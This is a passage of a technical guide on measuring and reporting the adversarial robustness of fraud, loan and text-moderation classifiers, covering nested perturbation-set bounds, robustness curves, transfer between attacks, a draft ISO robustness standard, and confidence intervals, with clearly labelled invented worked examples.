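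Cost limits do not determine whether an altered record is valid. Kireev and colleagues deliberately drop the requirement that the correct answer stay the same, because they consider any attack that achieves its goal within budget a threat. This makes no difference for card fraud, since a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent if the thief uses an iPhone. In the loan data, however, some changes could make the borrower a better risk, so a changed prediction would be correct. They also avoided columns that depend on one another, so the method as tested would need extra rules to handle the instalment formula.

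To account for naturalness in an attacker's profit, Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from getting caught. If a conspicuous change adds a 10% chance that a fraudster loses a \$200 payment, it costs \$20 more than its market price. People who would limit changes by how suspicious they look and people who would limit them by cost could then focus their disagreement on the probability of detection, although it may be hard to estimate.

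### Bounds that hold whoever is right

A bank can't be sure what attackers pay on darknet markets, but Kireev and colleagues point out that it needs only a lower bound on each price. If the true prices are at least that high, the bank has already allowed for every change a real attacker can afford.

The same reasoning works for any dispute in which the sets are nested. Let $C(x)$ be a core set of changes that everyone accepts as fair, $D(x)$ the disputed set, and $G(x)$ a generous set that includes anything that anyone has seriously proposed:

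$$C(x)\subseteq D(x)\subseteq G(x).$$

True robust accuracy, written $R$ here, can only fall or stay the same as the set grows, so

$$R(G)\le R(D)\le R(C).$$

An attack on the core puts an upper bound $M(C)$ on $R(C)$, and certificates for the generous set put a lower bound $K(G)$ on $R(G)$. Therefore

$$K(G)\le R(G)\le R(D)\le R(C)\le M(C).$$

Suppose an attack on the core leaves 62% of 1,000 test inputs correct, and certificates for the generous set cover 35%. The true robust accuracy on the disputed set then lies between 35% and 62%, whichever version of that set is adopted. On 380 inputs, the model is already wrong or fails on a change that everybody accepts. On 350, it withstands every proposed change. The choice of version can affect the result only on the remaining 270. If an input appears in both of the first two groups, either the code has a mistake or the core isn't inside the generous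 set.

An attack on the generous set is usually much easier to run than a certificate, but it can't replace one, because it gives no lower bound on the disputed figure, $R(D)$. If the attack leaves 40% correct, it shows only that $R(G)\le 40\%$. $R(D)$ is also at least as high as $R(G)$, but it could be above or below 40%. It could be 20% if the attack missed many successes, some of them inside the disputed set, or 60% if all the attack's successes used changes outside that set. For a similar reason, a certificate for the core gives no lower bound on $R(D)$.

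The attack on the generous set can still be useful if the tester checks which successes fall inside $D(x)$. Each one that does proves that the model isn't robust on that input, so it can lower the upper bound from 62%. If the tester can enumerate $G(x)$ or solve the attack exactly, as with small tree ensembles, the result equals $R(G)$ and can replace the certificate.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' news classifier provides a real example. Levenshtein distance counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as two edits, but many people would call it one typing mistake. If either one edit or one such swap is allowed, the permitted changes include all one-edit changes, and none exceeds two edits. The classifier's robust accuracy for one edit, found by enumeration, was 62.1%, and its certified accuracy for two edits was 13.9%. Its true robust accuracy with swaps allowed is therefore between 13.9%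 and 62.1%. Running an attack on the swaps, or trying them all, would quickly narrow this wide range, since a story of 221 characters has at most 220 swaps.

The proposed sets often overlap without either containing the other. For example, one tester may permit natural synonyms but not misspellings, while another permits the reverse. The core is the changes that both accept, and the generous set is everything that either accepts. The bounds remain correct but may be useless. Here, the only version both testers accept may be the original text, which makes the upper bound equal to clean accuracy. Separate figures for synonyms and misspellings would be more informative.

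### Reporting a curve

When people agree on the kind of change and disagree only about the amount, the tester can report every amount at once. For each correctly classified input $x_i$, let $c_i$ be the cost of the cheapest successful change found in any run, or infinity if there is none. Measured robust accuracy at budget $b$ is then

$$M(b)=\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } c_i>b\}}{n}.$$

This curve starts at clean accuracy and can only fall as the budget rises. It takes little more work to produce than a single figure if the attack searches for successes that use little of the budget. An attack that stops at the first success within a large budget will often overstate the budget needed, which makes the model look more robust at small budgets than it is.

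Curves for two models can cross. Suppose a bank compares two fraud models using Kireev and colleagues' prices. Model A relies mainly on the type of card, and model B relies more on the device and email address. The invented figures below give the share of fraudulent payments each model still catches.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 80% | 76% |
| \$0.30 | 70% | 45% |
| \$20.30 | 20% | 40% |

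A tester who sets the budget at \$1 would recommend A, and one who sets it at \$30 would recommend B. Averaging over the curve doesn't help, because the average depends on the largest budget the tester includes.

Knowing what the attacker gains helps in setting attack strength. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 frauds are for \$15 and 400 are for \$500, that each model does equally well on small and large payments against the same attack, and that attackers will spend up to the amount they steal. They can afford to change the device and the email address on the \$15 payments, and everything on the \$500 payments. Model A catches $0.7\times600+0.2\times400=500$ frauds, and model B catches $0.45\times600+0.4\times400=430$. However, A lets through \$162,700 in fraud and B only \$124,950, because B catches more of the large payments. A bank that wants to minimize the money lost should choose B, even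 though A has the higher robust accuracy.

For text, the tester may need to vary a similarity threshold as well as the number of edits. Lowering the threshold only adds permitted texts, so the sets of permitted texts are nested here too. The table gives invented figures for measured robust accuracy.

| Minimum similarity | 1 word changed | Up to 3 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 84% | 80% | 79% |
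| 0.90 | 78% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 45% | 48% |

The 48% in the last row is higher than the 45% under a stricter limit, so the search missed some successful attacks, as it did for the two loan models. The tester should count every attack that succeeds under a stricter limit as a success under the looser ones too, which would lower the 48% to 45% or less.

The table also shows that the dispute over the number of words matters little at a similarity of 0.98 but a great deal at 0.80. Many of the texts at 0.80 may be invalid, so each cell needs its own estimate of the share of successes that are valid. The model that computes the similarity score also has weaknesses. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes attacking the constraints, which would show how often a text can change meaning and still score above the threshold.

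### Models that ignore too much

A generous perturbation set may include changes that alter the correct answer, so it is not always the safer choice for a tester, even though a model that withstands it also withstands the smaller sets it contains. If $x'$ is in $G(x)$ but has a different correct answer from $x$, a model that labels $x$ correctly and gives $x'$ the same label is wrong on $x'$. A certificate for $G(x)$ proves that the model gives every input in $G(x)$ the same label, and therefore that it will make this mistake.

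*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrates the problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its attack changes an image until people see a different digit, while staying within the distance that the model should tolerate. Models trained to be robust and models certified as robust for that distance kept predicting the original digit, and both were more vulnerable to this attack than ordinary models. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had reported a similar result on MNIST, which many researchers considered the one dataset where robustness was nearly solved.

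Those experiments use simple images, so they don't show how common the problem is in text or records, but the same reasoning applies there. The random-deletion certificates for spam detection often cover six word edits, including insertions. Suppose a filter has such a certificate for the legitimate message "Running late, see you at seven". If someone adds the six words "Text WIN to claim your prize", the certificate guarantees that the filter will still let the message through. The over-robust graph models made the same kind of error when they kept their answer after the more probable class had changed.

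Ordinary robust accuracy can't detect this, because it rewards a model for never changing its answer. Clean accuracy detects it only if the test set includes enough cases where the detail matters. A better check is to build a second set of altered inputs whose correct answers have changed, and report how often the model's answer changes too. For the comment filter, a tester could replace each slur with a neutral name for the same group, keep the comments that judges no longer consider abusive, and count how many the filter still blocks.

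Kireev and colleagues trained models with every column that the attacker could change set to zero, which makes the models immune to these attacks, and measured the effect on accuracy. These models are a useful comparison for defences.

| Data | All columns | Changeable columns hidden | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
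| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

Hiding the columns barely reduces accuracy for the Twitter bots, so no elaborate defence is worthwhile there. For the home loans, it removes more than two-thirds of the model's advantage over the random baseline. Any other defence should at least beat the accuracy in the middle column of the table, since hiding the columns already gives complete robustness to these changes.

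### Whether one attack can stand in for another

Disputes about the perturbation set would matter less if robustness to one kind of change also brought robustness to others. The nested-set argument guarantees this only for subsets of the tested set, so experiments are needed to find out whether robustness extends to other changes.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, protects a model against a realistic attack. For text, they trained DistilBERT on DeepWordBug's misspellings and attacked it with TextFooler. For network traffic, they trained on examples from the image attack PGD, none of which satisfied the data's constraints, and attacked with FENCE, which adjusts related columns together so that the records remain possible. For malware, they again trained on PGD examples and attacked with AIMED, which edits real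 Windows programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
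| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

More training on the unrealistic examples didn't help. Models trained for 20 rounds instead of 5 on the misspelled texts, or on 6,000 altered malware records instead of 1,500, never did as well as models trained on realistic examples.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the examples. On the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved records in nearly the same direction, and both changed the same column most, the number of bytes sent through a port that web traffic uses. On malware, PGD and AIMED moved records in quite different directions, and AIMED moved them much further. The size of the changes may therefore explain part of the malware result. A fairer test of realism would compare realistic and unrealistic changes of similar size. Training on MOEVA's output, which obeys the rules, left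 accuracy at 75.8%, slightly below that of the ordinary model, so obeying the rules didn't help by itself.

FENCE is a gradient-based attack, so a score of 100% on the botnet data shows only that PGD training stops FENCE. A genetic search might still break the same model, as one broke some of Simonetto and colleagues' botnet models.

Whether an attack is labeled "realistic" or "unrealistic" also depends on how naturalness is judged, which is disputed. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat TextFooler as realistic, although human judges gave it mixed ratings. For the abusive user Chen and colleagues consider, misspellings would be the realistic attack. Without those labels, the text results show that training on misspellings gives only limited protection against word swaps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found even less protection, with TextFooler's success rate still at about 95% after training on Charmer's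 edits.

Recent models have the same difficulty. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues tested three kinds of model that score texts: retrievers, which find passages that answer a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. They trained each kind against several attacks and then tried all the attacks on it. The table shows success rates for rerankers. "Simple edits" are typing errors and repeated, deleted or swapped words, and "token swaps" are replacements chosen with the gradient, as in HotFlip. Both attacks succeed if an irrelevant passage reaches first place. The last column gives how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raises the passage's score.

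| Trained against | Simple edits | Token swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| Token swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| All of these, plus noise on word vectors | 80.8% | 94.5% | 0.3% |

Training on token swaps gave no protection against inserted sentences, and training on inserted text gave none against token swaps. The ranking of the models depends on the column, since the reranker trained on simple edits beats the one trained on token swaps in the first column and loses to it in the other two. For reward models, however, training on inserted text also made token swaps harder, raising the average number of steps from 94 to 142, so a tester can't assume that the pattern for one kind of model holds for another.

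The number of steps an attack needs is useful for comparing models when almost every attack succeeds. Token swaps succeeded 100% of the time against every version of the retriever, so all the versions look equally weak by success rate. But the attack needed an average of 16 steps against the untrained version and 24 against the one with combined training. Those averages are points on a strength curve, and the two versions might have had very different success rates at a limit of 20 edits.

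Robustness to one attacker can also fail to carry over to another who makes the same changes but has a different motive. Kireev and colleagues trained models to resist an attacker with a fixed budget, then attacked them with one who spends more on valuable records. This training helped on the card payments but did little on the home loans, where the attacker made a larger profit against the model trained with a budget of 4,000 than against a model without this training. Training against the profit-seeking attacker worked better and improved robustness to both kinds. A lender who doesn't know what its attackers want should probably train against the profit-seeking one, but this result comes from only two datasets with assumed prices. Kireev and colleagues also warn that their defences depend on correct estimates of the attacker's costs, budget and gains.

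## Reporting the result against a threshold

A curve shows how robustness changes with attack strength, but a company deciding whether to release a model usually wants a yes or a no, which requires a threshold. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), numbered 24029-3, is a draft international standard on testing robustness with statistics, dated 8 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards body, and ISO's own page for the draft listed the same stage on 10 June.

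### What the draft requires

Under the draft, developers first specify the perturbations that the system should withstand. They should describe the type, variability and intensity of each one and justify the description. They must also set thresholds before the assessment, based on the task, the setting and existing good practice, and document their reasons. Testers then measure the effects of individual perturbations where possible, and of meaningful combinations.

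The result can take two main forms. A performance drop is the difference between the model's performance under normal conditions and under the perturbation. A failure rate is the percentage of test cases in which the model does not respond as it should. In both cases, the draft counts the model as robust if the measured figure is below the threshold.

For text, the draft suggests swapping random characters with their neighbours to imitate typos, or adding a random web address to the end of a social media post. The model fails either test if its output changes. A third test adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a sentiment model's confidence in "positive" does not fall noticeably. This test can catch some models that ignore too much, but none of the three involves a search for damaging changes.

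The draft covers attacks in a two-sentence clause. It proposes measuring the "misclassification rate of the input samples when subjected to a fixed maximum input perturbation", and the methods it names include the gradient attacks FGSM and PGD, which come from image recognition.

For text or records, an assessor has to replace the fixed maximum with a written perturbation set, like those for the comment filter and the loan model. The assessor also has to use a search that suits discrete inputs and have someone check that its outputs are valid. The threshold should include the attack and its query limit, since a model is much more likely to stay below 12% when the attack has 50 attempts per input than when it has 5,000.

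The assessor also has to say which figure the threshold applies to. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and the attack success rate is 10%. Its accuracy then drops by 9 percentage points, to 81%, and its misclassification rate under attack is 19%. A 12% threshold is above the attack success rate and the accuracy drop but below the misclassification rate.

### Whether 10% is below 12%

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 200 inputs that the model originally classified correctly. The attack success rate is 10%, but another 200 inputs from the same source would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the rate might vary. If testers repeated the test many times with new inputs, about 95% of their intervals would contain the rate for the entire source.

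The Wilson interval suits small tests. It contains every rate $\theta$ that the observed rate $\hat\theta$ does not clearly contradict, which means every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for $\theta$ gives the formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025):

$$\frac{\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2N}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{2N}\sqrt{4N\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

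For 20 failures in 200, the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. The true failure rate could easily be above or below the 12% threshold, so it is unclear whether the model meets it.

The older Wald interval, $\hat\theta\pm z\sqrt{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N}$, gives 5.8% to 14.2% here, which is close to the Wilson interval, but it does much worse near 0% and 100%. After no failures in 200 inputs, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that failures never happen, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on simulated and real evaluations and recommends Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes.

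Both formulas assume that the inputs are independent. Suppose the 200 comments come from 50 users who wrote four each, and that results for the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The comments then provide only as much information as $200/(1+3\times0.2)=125$ independent ones, and the interval widens to between 5.9% and 16.5%. The questions in JevAdvBench similarly come from 71 scenarios, so Hu and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios at random instead of single questions.

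The draft's threshold clauses set no minimum sample size and do not mention sampling error. Under these clauses, a model with 20 failures in 200 counts as robust at a 12% threshold. So does a model with one failure in ten, although the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 1.8% to 40.4%.

Laboratories that test physical products have long dealt with this problem. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, calls a decision worthless if nobody considered uncertainty at any stage. Many published standards have no rule for taking uncertainty into account, and in that case the laboratory and its customer have to agree on one. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of accreditation bodies, says they should agree before the laboratory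 takes any measurements, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

A simple rule is to pass the model if the whole confidence interval for its failure rate is below the threshold, fail it if the whole interval is above, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. With 200 inputs and a 12% threshold, the model passes with 14 failures or fewer and fails with 34 or more.

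This rule often fails models that are only slightly better than the threshold. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass a 200-input test only about 9% of the time. The tester would need about 2,000 inputs to give it an 80% chance of passing. ISO's *Guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* (2022) accepts this drawback in exchange for rarely passing something that should fail, and recommends testing in two stages to reduce it. A tester could start with 200 inputs and add 1,800 only if the first result is inconclusive. This gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the risk of a false pass from 2.5% to at most 5%. The tester should fix the size of the second stage in advance, because someone who keeps adding inputs until the interval falls below the threshold is much more likely to pass a bad model.

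Even a clear pass applies only to the attack in the test, whereas a clear failure stands whatever later searches find.

### When the model's answer varies

A randomized model can give different answers to the same input. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that it doesn't make sense to sort altered inputs into those that fool such a model and those that don't, because the same input can do either. Each altered input has some probability $q$ of producing a wrong answer, so the tester has to decide what counts as a flip.

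| Chance of a wrong answer on each run | Wrong on one run | Wrong on at least two of three | Wrong at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 89.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 89.6% | Nearly 100% |

The right rule for counting an attack as successful depends on how the attacker can use the model. A single run is appropriate when the attacker has only one try, like a loan applicant who can apply only once. Hu and colleagues require two wrong answers out of three, which is appropriate when the tester wants to know whether the alteration changed the model's usual answer. When the attacker can retry, like a troll who can repost the same comment until it appears, one wrong answer in ten runs should count as a success.

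If one wrong answer in several runs counts as a successful attack, the tester should run the unaltered input the same number of times, since it may also produce a wrong answer by chance. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines attacks meant to make chatbots produce harmful answers, notes that under such a rule anyone can raise an attack's success rate by sampling more often. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same rule and the same number of runs.

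Repeated runs also give an imperfect judge more chances to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected attack success rates to account for harmless chatbot answers that an automated judge had wrongly flagged as harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, generates many samples and succeeds if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the correction.

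Randomness in a model's answers can also hide a broken attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers who control the model to fix the randomness and run the attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working properly.

Extra runs on the same inputs do not increase the sample size. Running 200 inputs three times each gives a better estimate for each input, but the confidence interval must still be based on a sample size of 200, not 600.

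### When the judges disagree

Suppose 26 of the 200 altered comments got past the filter, and three judges read them to check whether they were still abusive. All three said yes to 15 comments, two said yes to 5, one said yes to 4, and none said yes to 2.

| A success must satisfy | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 15 | 7.5% | 4.6% to 12.0% |
| At least two | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
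| At least one | 24 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

A tester who chose the two-judge rule in advance can report 10% as the main result. But others could dispute that rule, and the range covering all three versions, 4.6% to 17.2%, is about 50% wider than the interval for the two-judge rule alone.

The choice of judges adds more uncertainty. When the same three people read every comment, one lenient judge can raise the whole count. The ordinary interval would include this effect only if each comment had its own randomly chosen judges. Suppose the success rate varies between panels with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error from sampling the comments is 2.1 points, so the combined standard error is $\sqrt{2.1^2+2^2}=2.9$ points, and the interval for the two-judge rule widens to between 5.6% and 17.2%.

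Three judges are too few to estimate the effect of changing the panel. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for how raters behave across many items makes differences less statistically significant. For one toxicity dataset, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis treated raters as separate groups working through batches of items.

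The report should say how often the judges agreed. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) also recommends giving a confidence interval for agreement. Here the judges were unanimous on 17 of 26 comments, or 65%, with a confidence interval from 46% to 81%. UKAS's guidance includes a sample report on faded textiles that gives the inspector's error rate in a separate proficiency test. For comments, the closest equivalent is how the judges label unaltered comments.

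### A one-page report

This example applies the comment filter's specification to the same invented results. The attack is ROCKET, by Chen and colleagues, without its added words and with the edit limits enforced.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Comment filter 4.1, with all the text cleaning that the site uses |
| Threshold | Attack success rate below 12%, set before the test because moderators can remove about that share by hand |
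| Decision rule | Pass if the whole 95% interval is below 12%, fail if it is all above, otherwise inconclusive |
| Specification | At most two character edits per word in at most three words, ordinary keyboard characters only, and the comment must still be abusive |
| Inputs | 200 abusive comments that the filter caught in September, chosen at random, one per user |
| Attack and version | ROCKET, adapted to use only the permitted edits; code version 1.3, random seed 7 |
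| Queries | Up to 50 per comment and 9,168 in total |
| Repeat runs | All 26 altered comments that got through did so again on three resubmissions |
| Validity check | Three judges read the 26 comments mixed with 60 unaltered ones. At least two judges called 20 of the 26 abusive, and all three agreed on 17. A majority called 58 of the 60 unaltered comments abusive. |
| Result | 20 valid successes in 200, or 10% |
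| Interval | 6.6% to 14.9% (Wilson, 95%), or 4.6% to 17.2% across stricter and looser rules for the judges |
| False alarms | The filter blocked 31 of 1,000 harmless comments (3.1%) |
| Decision | Inconclusive |
| Claim supported | With 50 attempts per comment, this attack got a valid altered version of about 10% of previously caught comments past the filter. The test does not show whether the rate is below 12%, and other attacks may succeed more often. |

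Without the validity check, the reported rate would be 13%, above the 12% threshold, but the result would still be inconclusive.

### Three misstatements and their corrections

The claim "The filter meets the ISO standard for robustness" is incorrect because the December 2025 document is a draft, and its cover page says it may not be referred to as an International Standard. The draft also leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation, so meeting a threshold means little unless the report gives the number and the reason for it. A correct version would be: "We set a 12% threshold before the test, as the December 2025 draft requires. The measured rate was 10%, but the sample was too small to show that the true rate is below 12%."

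The report should say that the attack found no valid disguise for 180 of the 200 comments within 50 attempts each. Writing that "the filter blocks 90% of disguised comments" would misstate this result, because the 90% is a share of the original comments. The filter blocked a much larger share of the disguises, since only 26 of the 9,168 attempts (0.3%) got through. Neither figure predicts what share of disguised comments the filter would block in practice, which depends on which disguises people use and how often they try.

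A small difference in attack success rate may not show that one filter is more robust than another. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 200 comments (10%) against filter A and 16 of 200 (8%) against filter B. If both tests used the same comments, the tester should look at those where the attack beat only one filter. Say it beat both filters on 6 comments, only A on 14 and only B on 10. If the filters were equally robust, each of the 24 comments that beat only one filter would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur about 54% of the time. The test therefore gives almost no evidence that B is more robust.
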